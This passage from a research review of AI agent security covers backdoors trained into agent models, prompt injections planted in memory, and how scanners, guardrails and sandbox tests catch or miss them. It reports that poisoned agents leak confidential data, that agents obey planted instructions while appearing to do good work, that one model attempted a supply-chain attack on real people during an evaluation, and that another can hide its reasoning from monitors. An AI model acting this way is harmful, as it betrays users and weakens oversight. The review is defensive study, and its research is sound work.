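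The abstract's figure, that the agents leaked confidential data more than 80% of the time, is therefore conservative for these cases. Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the customer-service examples poisoned, a model with 3 billion parameters leaked data in 47% of tasks, while models with 7, 14 and 32 billion all did so in more than 99%.

The attack on the base model matters to anyone who downloads an open model and adapts it. Further training on thousands of clean examples at first made the agents better at their tasks, but it didn't remove the backdoor. However, the researchers had poisoned half of the original customer-service examples and a quarter of those from websites, and a backdoor trained with a smaller share of poisoned examples might not last as well.

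Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded a backdoored agent only for completing clean customer-service tasks. Its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its leak rate stayed between 99.6% and 99.7%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so there were no leaks for the training to correct. Even if the trigger had appeared, a reward based only on the outcome would not penalise a leak if the agent still completed the user's task.

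This study also found that natural-looking triggers work better than random ones. On websites, with 5% of the examples poisoned, a natural-looking trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random string of the same length. Both triggers appeared in the same benchmark, so the result supports Hu and colleagues' finding without the problem of mismatched tasks.

### The safeguards that failed

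Boisvert and colleagues first tried to catch the poisoned examples before training. They used four guardrail models, which developers run alongside an agent or over a dataset to flag harmful content. When the attacker had poisoned the examples directly, none of the four caught more than 8% of them. The model that caught the most also flagged about half of the clean customer-service examples, because those contain addresses and card details.

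Two guardrail models that monitored the finished agent did little better. After an attack through the environment, the leak rate stayed at 100% in customer service and between 85% and 93% on websites. The researchers argue that these models fail because they judge each step in isolation. Sending a customer's details to a server may be part of the agent's job, and only the user's request and the earlier steps show whether it is.

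The third kind of safeguard examines how training has changed a model's weights and flags tasks that make unusually strong use of those changes. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless website tasks, which makes it useless in practice. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the examples of normal activity they gave the detector, which differed from the agent's real tasks. Better examples might make the method usable, although a developer who downloads a model may not have them.

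### How planted text becomes part of a model

The attack through the environment begins with ordinary indirect prompt injection. Developers often have a strong model, the teacher, explore websites or use tools, and then train a cheaper model, the student, on the transcripts. If an outsider has hidden a harmful instruction in one of the pages, and the teacher follows it and then continues its task, the transcript shows the page followed by the harmful action. A student trained on that transcript learns to respond to such pages in the same way.

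Planted text normally changes only the agent's persistent state. Reusing transcripts for training also changes the weights,

θ′ = g(θ, h(1), h(2), ..., h(n))

where g is the training procedure and each h is the record of one interaction. Once an outsider's text has influenced θ′, deleting the web page or clearing the agent's memory no longer removes its effect.

In the website experiment, other language models checked the teacher's transcripts and kept only those that looked like sensible attempts at a task. The final dataset of about 54,000 examples still contained 1,242 poisoned ones. One guardrail model caught 69.3% of these with no false alarms, which would have left more than 370 in the data. It caught a far larger share than when the attacker had poisoned the examples directly, probably because the hidden instruction was still visible in the transcripts.

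After training, the students obeyed the planted instruction in 100% of the customer-service tasks, up from 17%, and in about 92% of the website tasks, up from 41%. Part of the increase could come from the students getting better at using their tools, since training also roughly doubled their success rate on customer-service tasks.

At test time, the trigger was the full planted instruction, which the students could still read. Training had therefore made them vulnerable to one particular prompt injection. A hidden backdoor in the stricter sense would respond to a harmless-looking cue with no instruction attached. The researchers demonstrated this only for the other two entry points.

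The transcripts in this study came from agents the researchers sent out to collect data. A company that trained a model on its customers' agent sessions could take in planted text the same way, but the study did not test that. That possibility would be a good reason to screen such sessions for injected instructions before training on them, even when nobody reported any harm at the time.

### Microsoft's scanner

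Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. Microsoft's February 2026 post introduces a scanner that looks for backdoors in the model itself, without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner in detail, including the three signatures it relies on.

When the trigger appears, the internal activity of a model with a backdoor changes. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them, which appears as two separate triangles on a diagram of attention. The model's output also becomes much less varied, because the trigger pushes it towards one response.

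The second signature is that these models tend to reveal the data used to plant the backdoor. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that these models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. If the scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, the model often writes out a whole poisoned example, including the trigger.

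The third is that a fragment or altered version of the trigger often activates the backdoor, so the scanner can expose the backdoor without recovering the whole trigger.

The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model, using different sampling settings, and looks for strings that keep recurring. It then scores each candidate string x by placing it before a few ordinary prompts p:

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

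A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is mainly the randomness of the output, and D measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. The other symbols are weights on these terms. A real trigger should make all three terms small, so the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they had made themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In the fixed-response test, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. The 41 fixed-response models also shared one trigger and one response, so the test covered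 a variety of models but not of backdoors.

Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who reach a model only through an API can't use it. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss some other kinds of trigger. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

The scanner has two further limits that matter for agents. Its last step needs a way to measure the harmful behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code, so finding a backdoor that misuses a tool would require a third. They also assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model. Hu and colleagues planted theirs in pretraining, and several later stages of training might make the poisoned examples harder to extract. Neither paper tests the scanner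 on such a model.

### How exact a trigger must be

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the third signature by keeping only some of the trigger's tokens, chosen at random. In the smallest model family they tested, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter model usually needed three of the trigger's five tokens, and another model required a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger could also set off a trained backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

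Hu and colleagues designed their ordinary trigger to be broad. It worked as well on file paths the model had never seen as on those in the poisoned data, as long as the path contained the company's name.

An attacker has reason to want a stricter trigger, because a backdoor that responds to near misses is easier to find by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could teach a model to ignore near misses, which would weaken the scanner, but they did not test this. Matsuoka describes an experiment, Back-Reveal, that suggests good precision is possible. Researchers trained three open models to send out their session memory when certain ordinary words appeared together. Combinations of two or three words set off the backdoor more than 96% of the time on average, with false positives below 0.3%.

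### When the trigger is a meaning

A trigger can also be a meaning that users might express in many ways, so a scanner has no fixed string to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote a fictional villain whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of one series of novels. Merely mentioning the novels was not supposed to trigger the quotation.

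They had this model write 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether it would reproduce the poisoned data. Only one text related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of one of the books, which would not have triggered the behaviour. This tests the idea behind Microsoft's second signature on only one backdoor, and it does not test the full scanner, which uses formatting markers and many sampling settings. Still, the result fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' statement that they focused on fixed triggers.

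Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The method then scores a new prompt x by how far apart the two models still are:

s(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

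where h is a model's activations at one layer and the sum runs over all layers. A high score means that the suspect model is doing something the clean one did not learn.

On all eight models with backdoors, prompts containing the real trigger scored at least 4.8 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Related prompts also scored highly, which matters more because an auditor would not have the real trigger. For the novels, general questions about the series scored more than three standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The method also ranked the one relevant text second among the 512, so an auditor could combine the two approaches by generating many texts and scoring them.

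The researchers also trained versions of this model to evade the method. In every version, the backdoor worked in fewer than half the cases where it should have. This is encouraging, but they tried this on only one backdoor.

The method was tested only on suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their backdoors changed what the models wrote, not which tools they used. A few test prompts were deliberately close to the triggers. The signal was much weaker when the clean model came from a different family. If the trigger is an arbitrary memorised string, it has no related prompts, so the method can show that something is wrong with the model but is not expected to find the trigger. The method produces a ranked list that a person still has to interpret.

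Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that an auditor already knows the harmful action and wants to find out what situation would cause it. Their tools recovered triggers based on meaning in toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

### The two kinds side by side

In the table, E marks an entry that rests on experiments and R one that rests on reasoning.

| | Trained backdoor | Planted text |
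|---|---|---|
| Who can plant it | Someone who controls training examples, a base model, or a page or tool used in collecting transcripts (E); someone who publishes enough web pages (R) | Anyone whose text the agent reads and saves (E) |
| When | In pretraining or any later training (E) | At any time while the agent is in use (E) |
| Where the condition is | The model's weights (E) | Session history, memory, a skill or a file (E) |
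| What a session reset removes | Nothing (E) | Text in the session history, but not in memory, skills or files (E) |
| What a change of model removes | The backdoor, unless the new model has it too (R) | Nothing, though the new model may be better at resisting the text (E) |
| Whether people can read it | Not directly, though a scanner with access to the weights can recover some triggers (E) | Yes, if they look in the right place, though a false fact may look like any other note (E) |
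| How exact the trigger must be | Often only approximate (E); an attacker may be able to make it stricter (R) | Often any related request will do, if the agent retrieves the text (E) |
| How to remove it | Replace the model with a clean one (R); further clean training failed in tests (E) | Delete the text and every copy of it (R) |

The evidence that planted text still works after an agent's model is replaced is indirect. No study described here replaced the model in a working agent and then waited for the trigger. But Pulipaka and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with false memories, some of which another model had worded. The memories are plain text, so a new model could probably read them.

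If a model has a backdoor, a replacement from the same family could have it too. Many open models are adaptations of the same few base models, and in Boisvert and colleagues' tests, a backdoor in the base model survived clean training. Matsuoka recommends going back to an exact version known to be good and withdrawing everything derived from the bad one. For planted text, Matsuoka recommends rebuilding the memory from records whose origin is known. Few agents keep such records, and Yang and colleagues found that copies of a false memory can survive in other notes.

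A poisoned model can affect everyone who uses it, whereas a planted memory usually affects one user, unless many users share the same memory store. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no incident in which a hidden condition, whether trained in or planted, lay dormant in many agents and then caused widespread destruction.

Some defences work against both backdoors and planted text because they do not depend on where the condition is. Matsuoka notes that a leak requires a trigger, access to a secret, permission to act, a way to send the data out and someone to receive it, and that removing any one of these prevents the leak. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's permissions and checking risky commands before they run. These measures matter especially for their ordinary trigger, the company's own name, because a company can't filter that out of its employees'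 requests.

After an incident, an investigator could try to tell a trained backdoor from planted text by running the same request twice more, once with the original model and an empty memory, and once with a different model and the original memory. If the harmful action disappears only when the memory is empty, planted text is the more likely cause. But if the memory contained the trigger for a trained backdoor, emptying it would stop the harmful action and leave the backdoor in the model, where the trigger could activate it again.

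## What sandbox tests can bring out before deployment

A sandbox test runs an agent in an isolated or simulated environment, where its actions should do no real harm. Before release, developers can use one to investigate whether the agent already has a harmful delayed behaviour, or whether it would act on an instruction that someone plants later.

A test could find a trained backdoor, because it is in the weights before release. Planted text often arrives after release, on a web page or in an email that doesn't exist at the time of the test. In those cases, a test can measure only how readily the agent saves such text and acts on it.

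A single run that triggers a backdoor proves that it exists. Susceptibility to planted instructions is measured as a rate, which holds only for the text, task and agent tested, so an agent that ignored ten hostile memos may still obey the eleventh.

Some planted text may already be present at deployment, in skills a company installs from strangers, outside tools it connects or memory it carries over from an older agent. People can read all of this before the agent starts work.

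### Six conditions for a visible failure

A clean result can mean that the attack never had a chance to work. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) reports several such results in one series of tests, and other studies suggest there are more. A test can reveal a failure only if six conditions hold.

| Condition | A result that shows why it matters |
|---|---|
| The agent encounters the planted text | Leong saw no leaks in 210 runs because the document store did not contain the planted memo |
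| The agent saves it | In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of the false memories meant to change its actions |
| The agent gets it back later | With the Letta memory system, planted text affected no later tasks once Yang and colleagues had filled the memory |
| The trigger occurs | Attacks on Qwen3.5-Plus succeeded 12% of the time with one kind of cue and 88% with another, as Li and colleagues found |
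| The tools and the task permit the act | GPT-5.4 leaked in none of 40 runs when the user wanted a draft and in all 20 when the user wanted the email sent |
| The scoring notices | In Wang and colleagues' tests, most agents that followed the attacker also finished the user's task in an orderly way |

A run that misses one of these conditions is not a pass, because it gives no evidence about the steps that follow.

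Testers can check some conditions directly. Li and colleagues dropped any candidate attack that an agent could not complete even when the user openly asked for it. After such a check, a failed attack is much more likely to come from the agent's behaviour than from a limit of the simulated tools.

Making sure that every condition holds makes a test less realistic. In Leong's comparison of defences, the document store held only three documents, and the agent asked for at least three results in 96% of searches, so those searches returned the hostile text whatever the agent was looking for. Wang and colleagues had the user explicitly ask the agent to adopt a working convention, and allowed one follow-up request if the agent hadn't saved it. Both choices make the later steps easier to measure, but the results don't show how often an agent would find and save such text in ordinary use.

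A test also has to remove the hostile text before the trigger occurs. In 1,480 of Leong's 2,520 attack runs on open models, the agent searched the document store again during one of the harmless sessions, which returned the hostile text to its context. Leong concedes that memory alone may not explain why the attack persisted in the models that did this. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the hostile content and starting a new session.

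Checking what the agent saved is useful but not fully reliable. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 5.5 ranked products while running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An image on a seller's page contained an instruction to remember to put the lowest-scoring product first. In a later session without the page, the agent favoured that product in 40.0% of runs, compared with 2.5% after a clean image. In six runs, the agent followed the instruction even though the researchers had found no saved copy of it. Either their check missed something or the image influenced the agent in some other way.

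### Scoring an attack that looks like good work

Wang and colleagues built MemHarmBench, a benchmark of 288 cases made from 24 attack templates in 12 work settings. They scored each later session separately on whether the agent made the attacker's choice, whether it completed the user's task, and whether the log contained anomalies such as loops or contradictions. In one example, a note changes who should receive an expense reimbursement, and the agent later writes the expense summary the user wanted but names the wrong recipient.

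In runs where agents had saved an instruction from outside content, they followed the attacker 68.3% of the time on average. In 55.7% of all runs with a saved instruction, they followed the attacker while also completing the task and showing no anomaly. A tester who looked only for unfinished work or erratic behaviour would therefore have missed about four in five successful attacks (55.7 / 68.3 ≈ 0.82).

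How often an attack succeeded while the run appeared normal depended heavily on the attacker's goal. This happened in 83% of runs when the goal was to corrupt code, data or settings. Attacks meant to disrupt operations or waste resources were easier to notice, with anomalies in 31% of runs. A benchmark made up mostly of disruptive attacks would therefore make its scoring look better than it is.

A model's own commentary is also a poor guide to what it will do. When Leong tested coding agents that reviewed proposed software changes, models that described an injected instruction as suspicious often carried it out anyway. Leong identified the warnings by keyword and treats the execution figures as an upper bound, so how often this happens is uncertain. Still, a scorer that credits a warning should also check what the agent did next.

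### Tests that span several sessions

*InjecAgent* and *AgentDojo*, two widely used benchmarks from 2024, mainly cover attacks that take effect within one session, according to *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026). That paper's own benchmark has 486 cases that span two sessions. In the first, the agent receives the hostile request and may save it. The researchers then end the session, discard the conversation and start a new session in which only the stored state survives. This rules out the old conversation as the cause of any later failure.

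Real agents do other work while a planted instruction waits, and this work can change what they have stored. *Bad Memory* (2026) therefore alternates two kinds of session. In a probe session, the user sets a harmless task that tests whether planted text affects the agent. In a stabilization session, the user sets an unrelated task that may lead the agent to merge or rewrite its notes. Running probes before and after a stabilization session can show whether the text survives. If the two probes use different hostile texts, the test can also show whether attacks build up in the same memory.

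Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a gap by placing zero, two or four unrelated sessions before the trigger. Among agents that had saved the instruction, the share that followed it fell from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. With each model, nine attacks that worked with no gap failed after four sessions, but three that had failed with no gap worked. A tester who discards a case after one failed trigger would miss attacks that fail at first and work later, which Li and colleagues also found when they triggered failed attacks again.

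Testers should run the whole agent, not just its model. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini-2.5-Flash changed the rate at which agents followed saved instructions by 1.4 percentage points in OpenClaw and 3.1 in Claude Code. Switching between the two agent systems changed it by 12.5 to 17.0 points. The systems keep different kinds of state, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but testers can't assume that a model's result in one product will hold in another.

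### Rare triggers and clean records

Suppose a trigger occurs in 1% of an agent's ordinary tasks. If a tester picks 50 tasks at random, the chance that at least one includes the trigger is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

In the other 61% of such tests, the agent would look safe because the trigger never appeared. The tester would need 299 tasks to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

A single appearance of the trigger may not expose the failure either. If the agent acts on the planted text in 30% of the tasks that include the trigger, the chance of seeing a failure in 50 random tasks is only about 14%. A tester who deliberately includes the trigger in ten runs would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure.

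Even then, a clean record leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If an agent fails in none of n runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p for which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs with the trigger and no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
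| 2,995 | 0.1% |

GPT-5.5 leaked in eight of 30 runs after ten clean ones, so ten clean runs are weak evidence that a model won't leak. Bounds on the leak rate apply only to the trigger, planted text and task tested. Forty clean runs with one memo and one request don't establish the rate for a different memo or request.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Leong's repeated runs on the open models were hardly independent, because they used temperature zero, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible.

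Tests with small samples can also miss modest improvements. Leong calculates that if an undefended agent leaks in 10% of runs and a defence stops every leak, comparing 40 runs without the defence to 40 with it would show a statistically significant difference only 21% of the time. A study of this size can detect a defence that stops an attack that nearly always works, but it can easily miss one that stops an attack that succeeds only occasionally.

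### Behaviour that changes under examination

Security analysts have long faced a similar problem with ordinary software. A logic bomb is hidden code that does damage only under a certain condition, such as a particular date. Some malware also checks for signs that it is running in an analyst's sandbox and does nothing harmful if it finds them. A clean run shows only that the program was harmless under those conditions, so analysts try to make the sandbox resemble an ordinary computer, supply likely triggers, and examine the code for parts that never ran.

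Testers can look for planted text by reading the agent's memory, skills and files, much as they would examine a program's code. They can't do this for a trained backdoor, which has no readable code.

Language models can infer that a test scenario is artificial, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

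How much weaker is unknown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audit of the same model. Awareness of being tested seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema finds almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Believing that it is in a simulation can apparently make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets people through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the evaluation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were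 part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The advice also seems right for tests of planted text, although the study did not include any. An agent that follows a stranger's instruction because it thinks the situation is fake might make the same mistake when the situation is real.

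### What one system card covers

Companies publish pre-release test results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, groups its prompt-injection tests by the kind of work the agent does: coding, using tools, operating a desktop computer and browsing the web. It lists no separate test in which text planted in one session waits for a trigger in another.

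Gray Swan, a security company, developed one of the tests with AISI and its American counterpart, along with several AI companies. The benchmark consists of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, spread over 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 with 15 attempts. These rates are very low, but they come from known attacks, and Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can create a false sense of security.

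Fable 5.1 was safer than Opus 5 in the other test, but it did worse against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios. Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.68% against Opus 5. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Shade had a large advantage over a real attacker because it had trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Neither test predicts how often attacks succeed in actual use.

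Set-up errors affect large evaluations too. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning because a default setting had changed. The published comparison between the two modes was therefore wrong.

Li and colleagues' results showed that even if immediate attacks on a model rarely succeed, delayed attacks need to be tested separately, though their main tests included no Claude models. Wang and colleagues' experiment with the seller's image suggests that at least one recent Claude model can be vulnerable to a delayed attack, but they tested a different model from the one in the system card.

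### The case for testing

Planted text has to exist somewhere before it can do harm, which gives testers a chance to find it. In 51.8% of Li and colleagues' tests of instructions planted in memory, the agent saved something and the attack then failed. A tester who looked only at the agent's behaviour would have counted these runs as successes for the agent, but also reading the memory could have revealed any hostile note before a later request triggered it.

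The tester can also choose the trigger, which avoids most of the problem with rare events. If an attacker relies on common user requests, such as sending an email or asking for a summary, the tester can try those too. This helps less with a trained backdoor that has an arbitrary trigger, since there may be no sensible list of candidates.

Developers can run useful tests without risking real money or accounts, since tests with simulated and real tools produced similar warnings in Li and colleagues' work. They don't need an exact success rate to decide that an agent should not be able to make payments based on a saved note.

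Controlled tests can also show which details affect an agent's behavior. Wang and colleagues kept a hostile instruction the same and changed only a field stating which records it applied to. When this field conflicted with the record in the task, agents using GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash both saved the instruction less often, by 20 percentage points. They also made the attacker's choice less often, by 20 points with GPT-5 and 15 with Gemini-2.5-Flash. But agents that saved the instruction despite the conflict still followed it more than 60% of the time. A developer could conclude that the agents respond to a mismatch when they write a note but need a stronger check when they use one.

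### The case for checks after release

A test before release covers one version of an agent. After release, owners add tools and skills, providers update models, and the agent's memory fills up. Any of these changes can alter how the agent responds to planted text, so a developer has good reason to repeat the tests after a major change.

Repeating sandbox tests won't cover attacks nobody has thought of, so Anthropic also runs safeguards while its products are in use. In many products, a detector inspects what tools return and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. In Claude Code, a classifier also blocks actions that seem dangerous. In the tests with Shade, turning on the detectors alone cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack from 31 to 18.

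These safeguards act at different points in a delayed attack. The detector could catch a hostile web page when the agent first reads it, and perhaps again if a memory tool returns the saved text. It might miss the saved text if the software loads memory straight into the system prompt, as Bedrock and HERMES do. A check on actions does not depend on how the text came back, but it may approve a payment the user requested even if the account number is false.

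A monitor, often another AI model, can also review the agent's actions and its written reasoning. AISI warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. For planted text, it therefore makes sense to monitor the stored notes and the actions, since neither check depends on the model revealing its reasoning.

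Sandbox tests can also be useful after release. An organisation could periodically copy an agent's current memory, skills and files into a sandbox, then make the requests most likely to trigger a harmful action. It would be testing for planted text as well as susceptibility, because the copy would include anything an outsider had already planted. To find a false account number, however, someone would still have to compare the agent's attempted payment with a record that the agent could not have changed.
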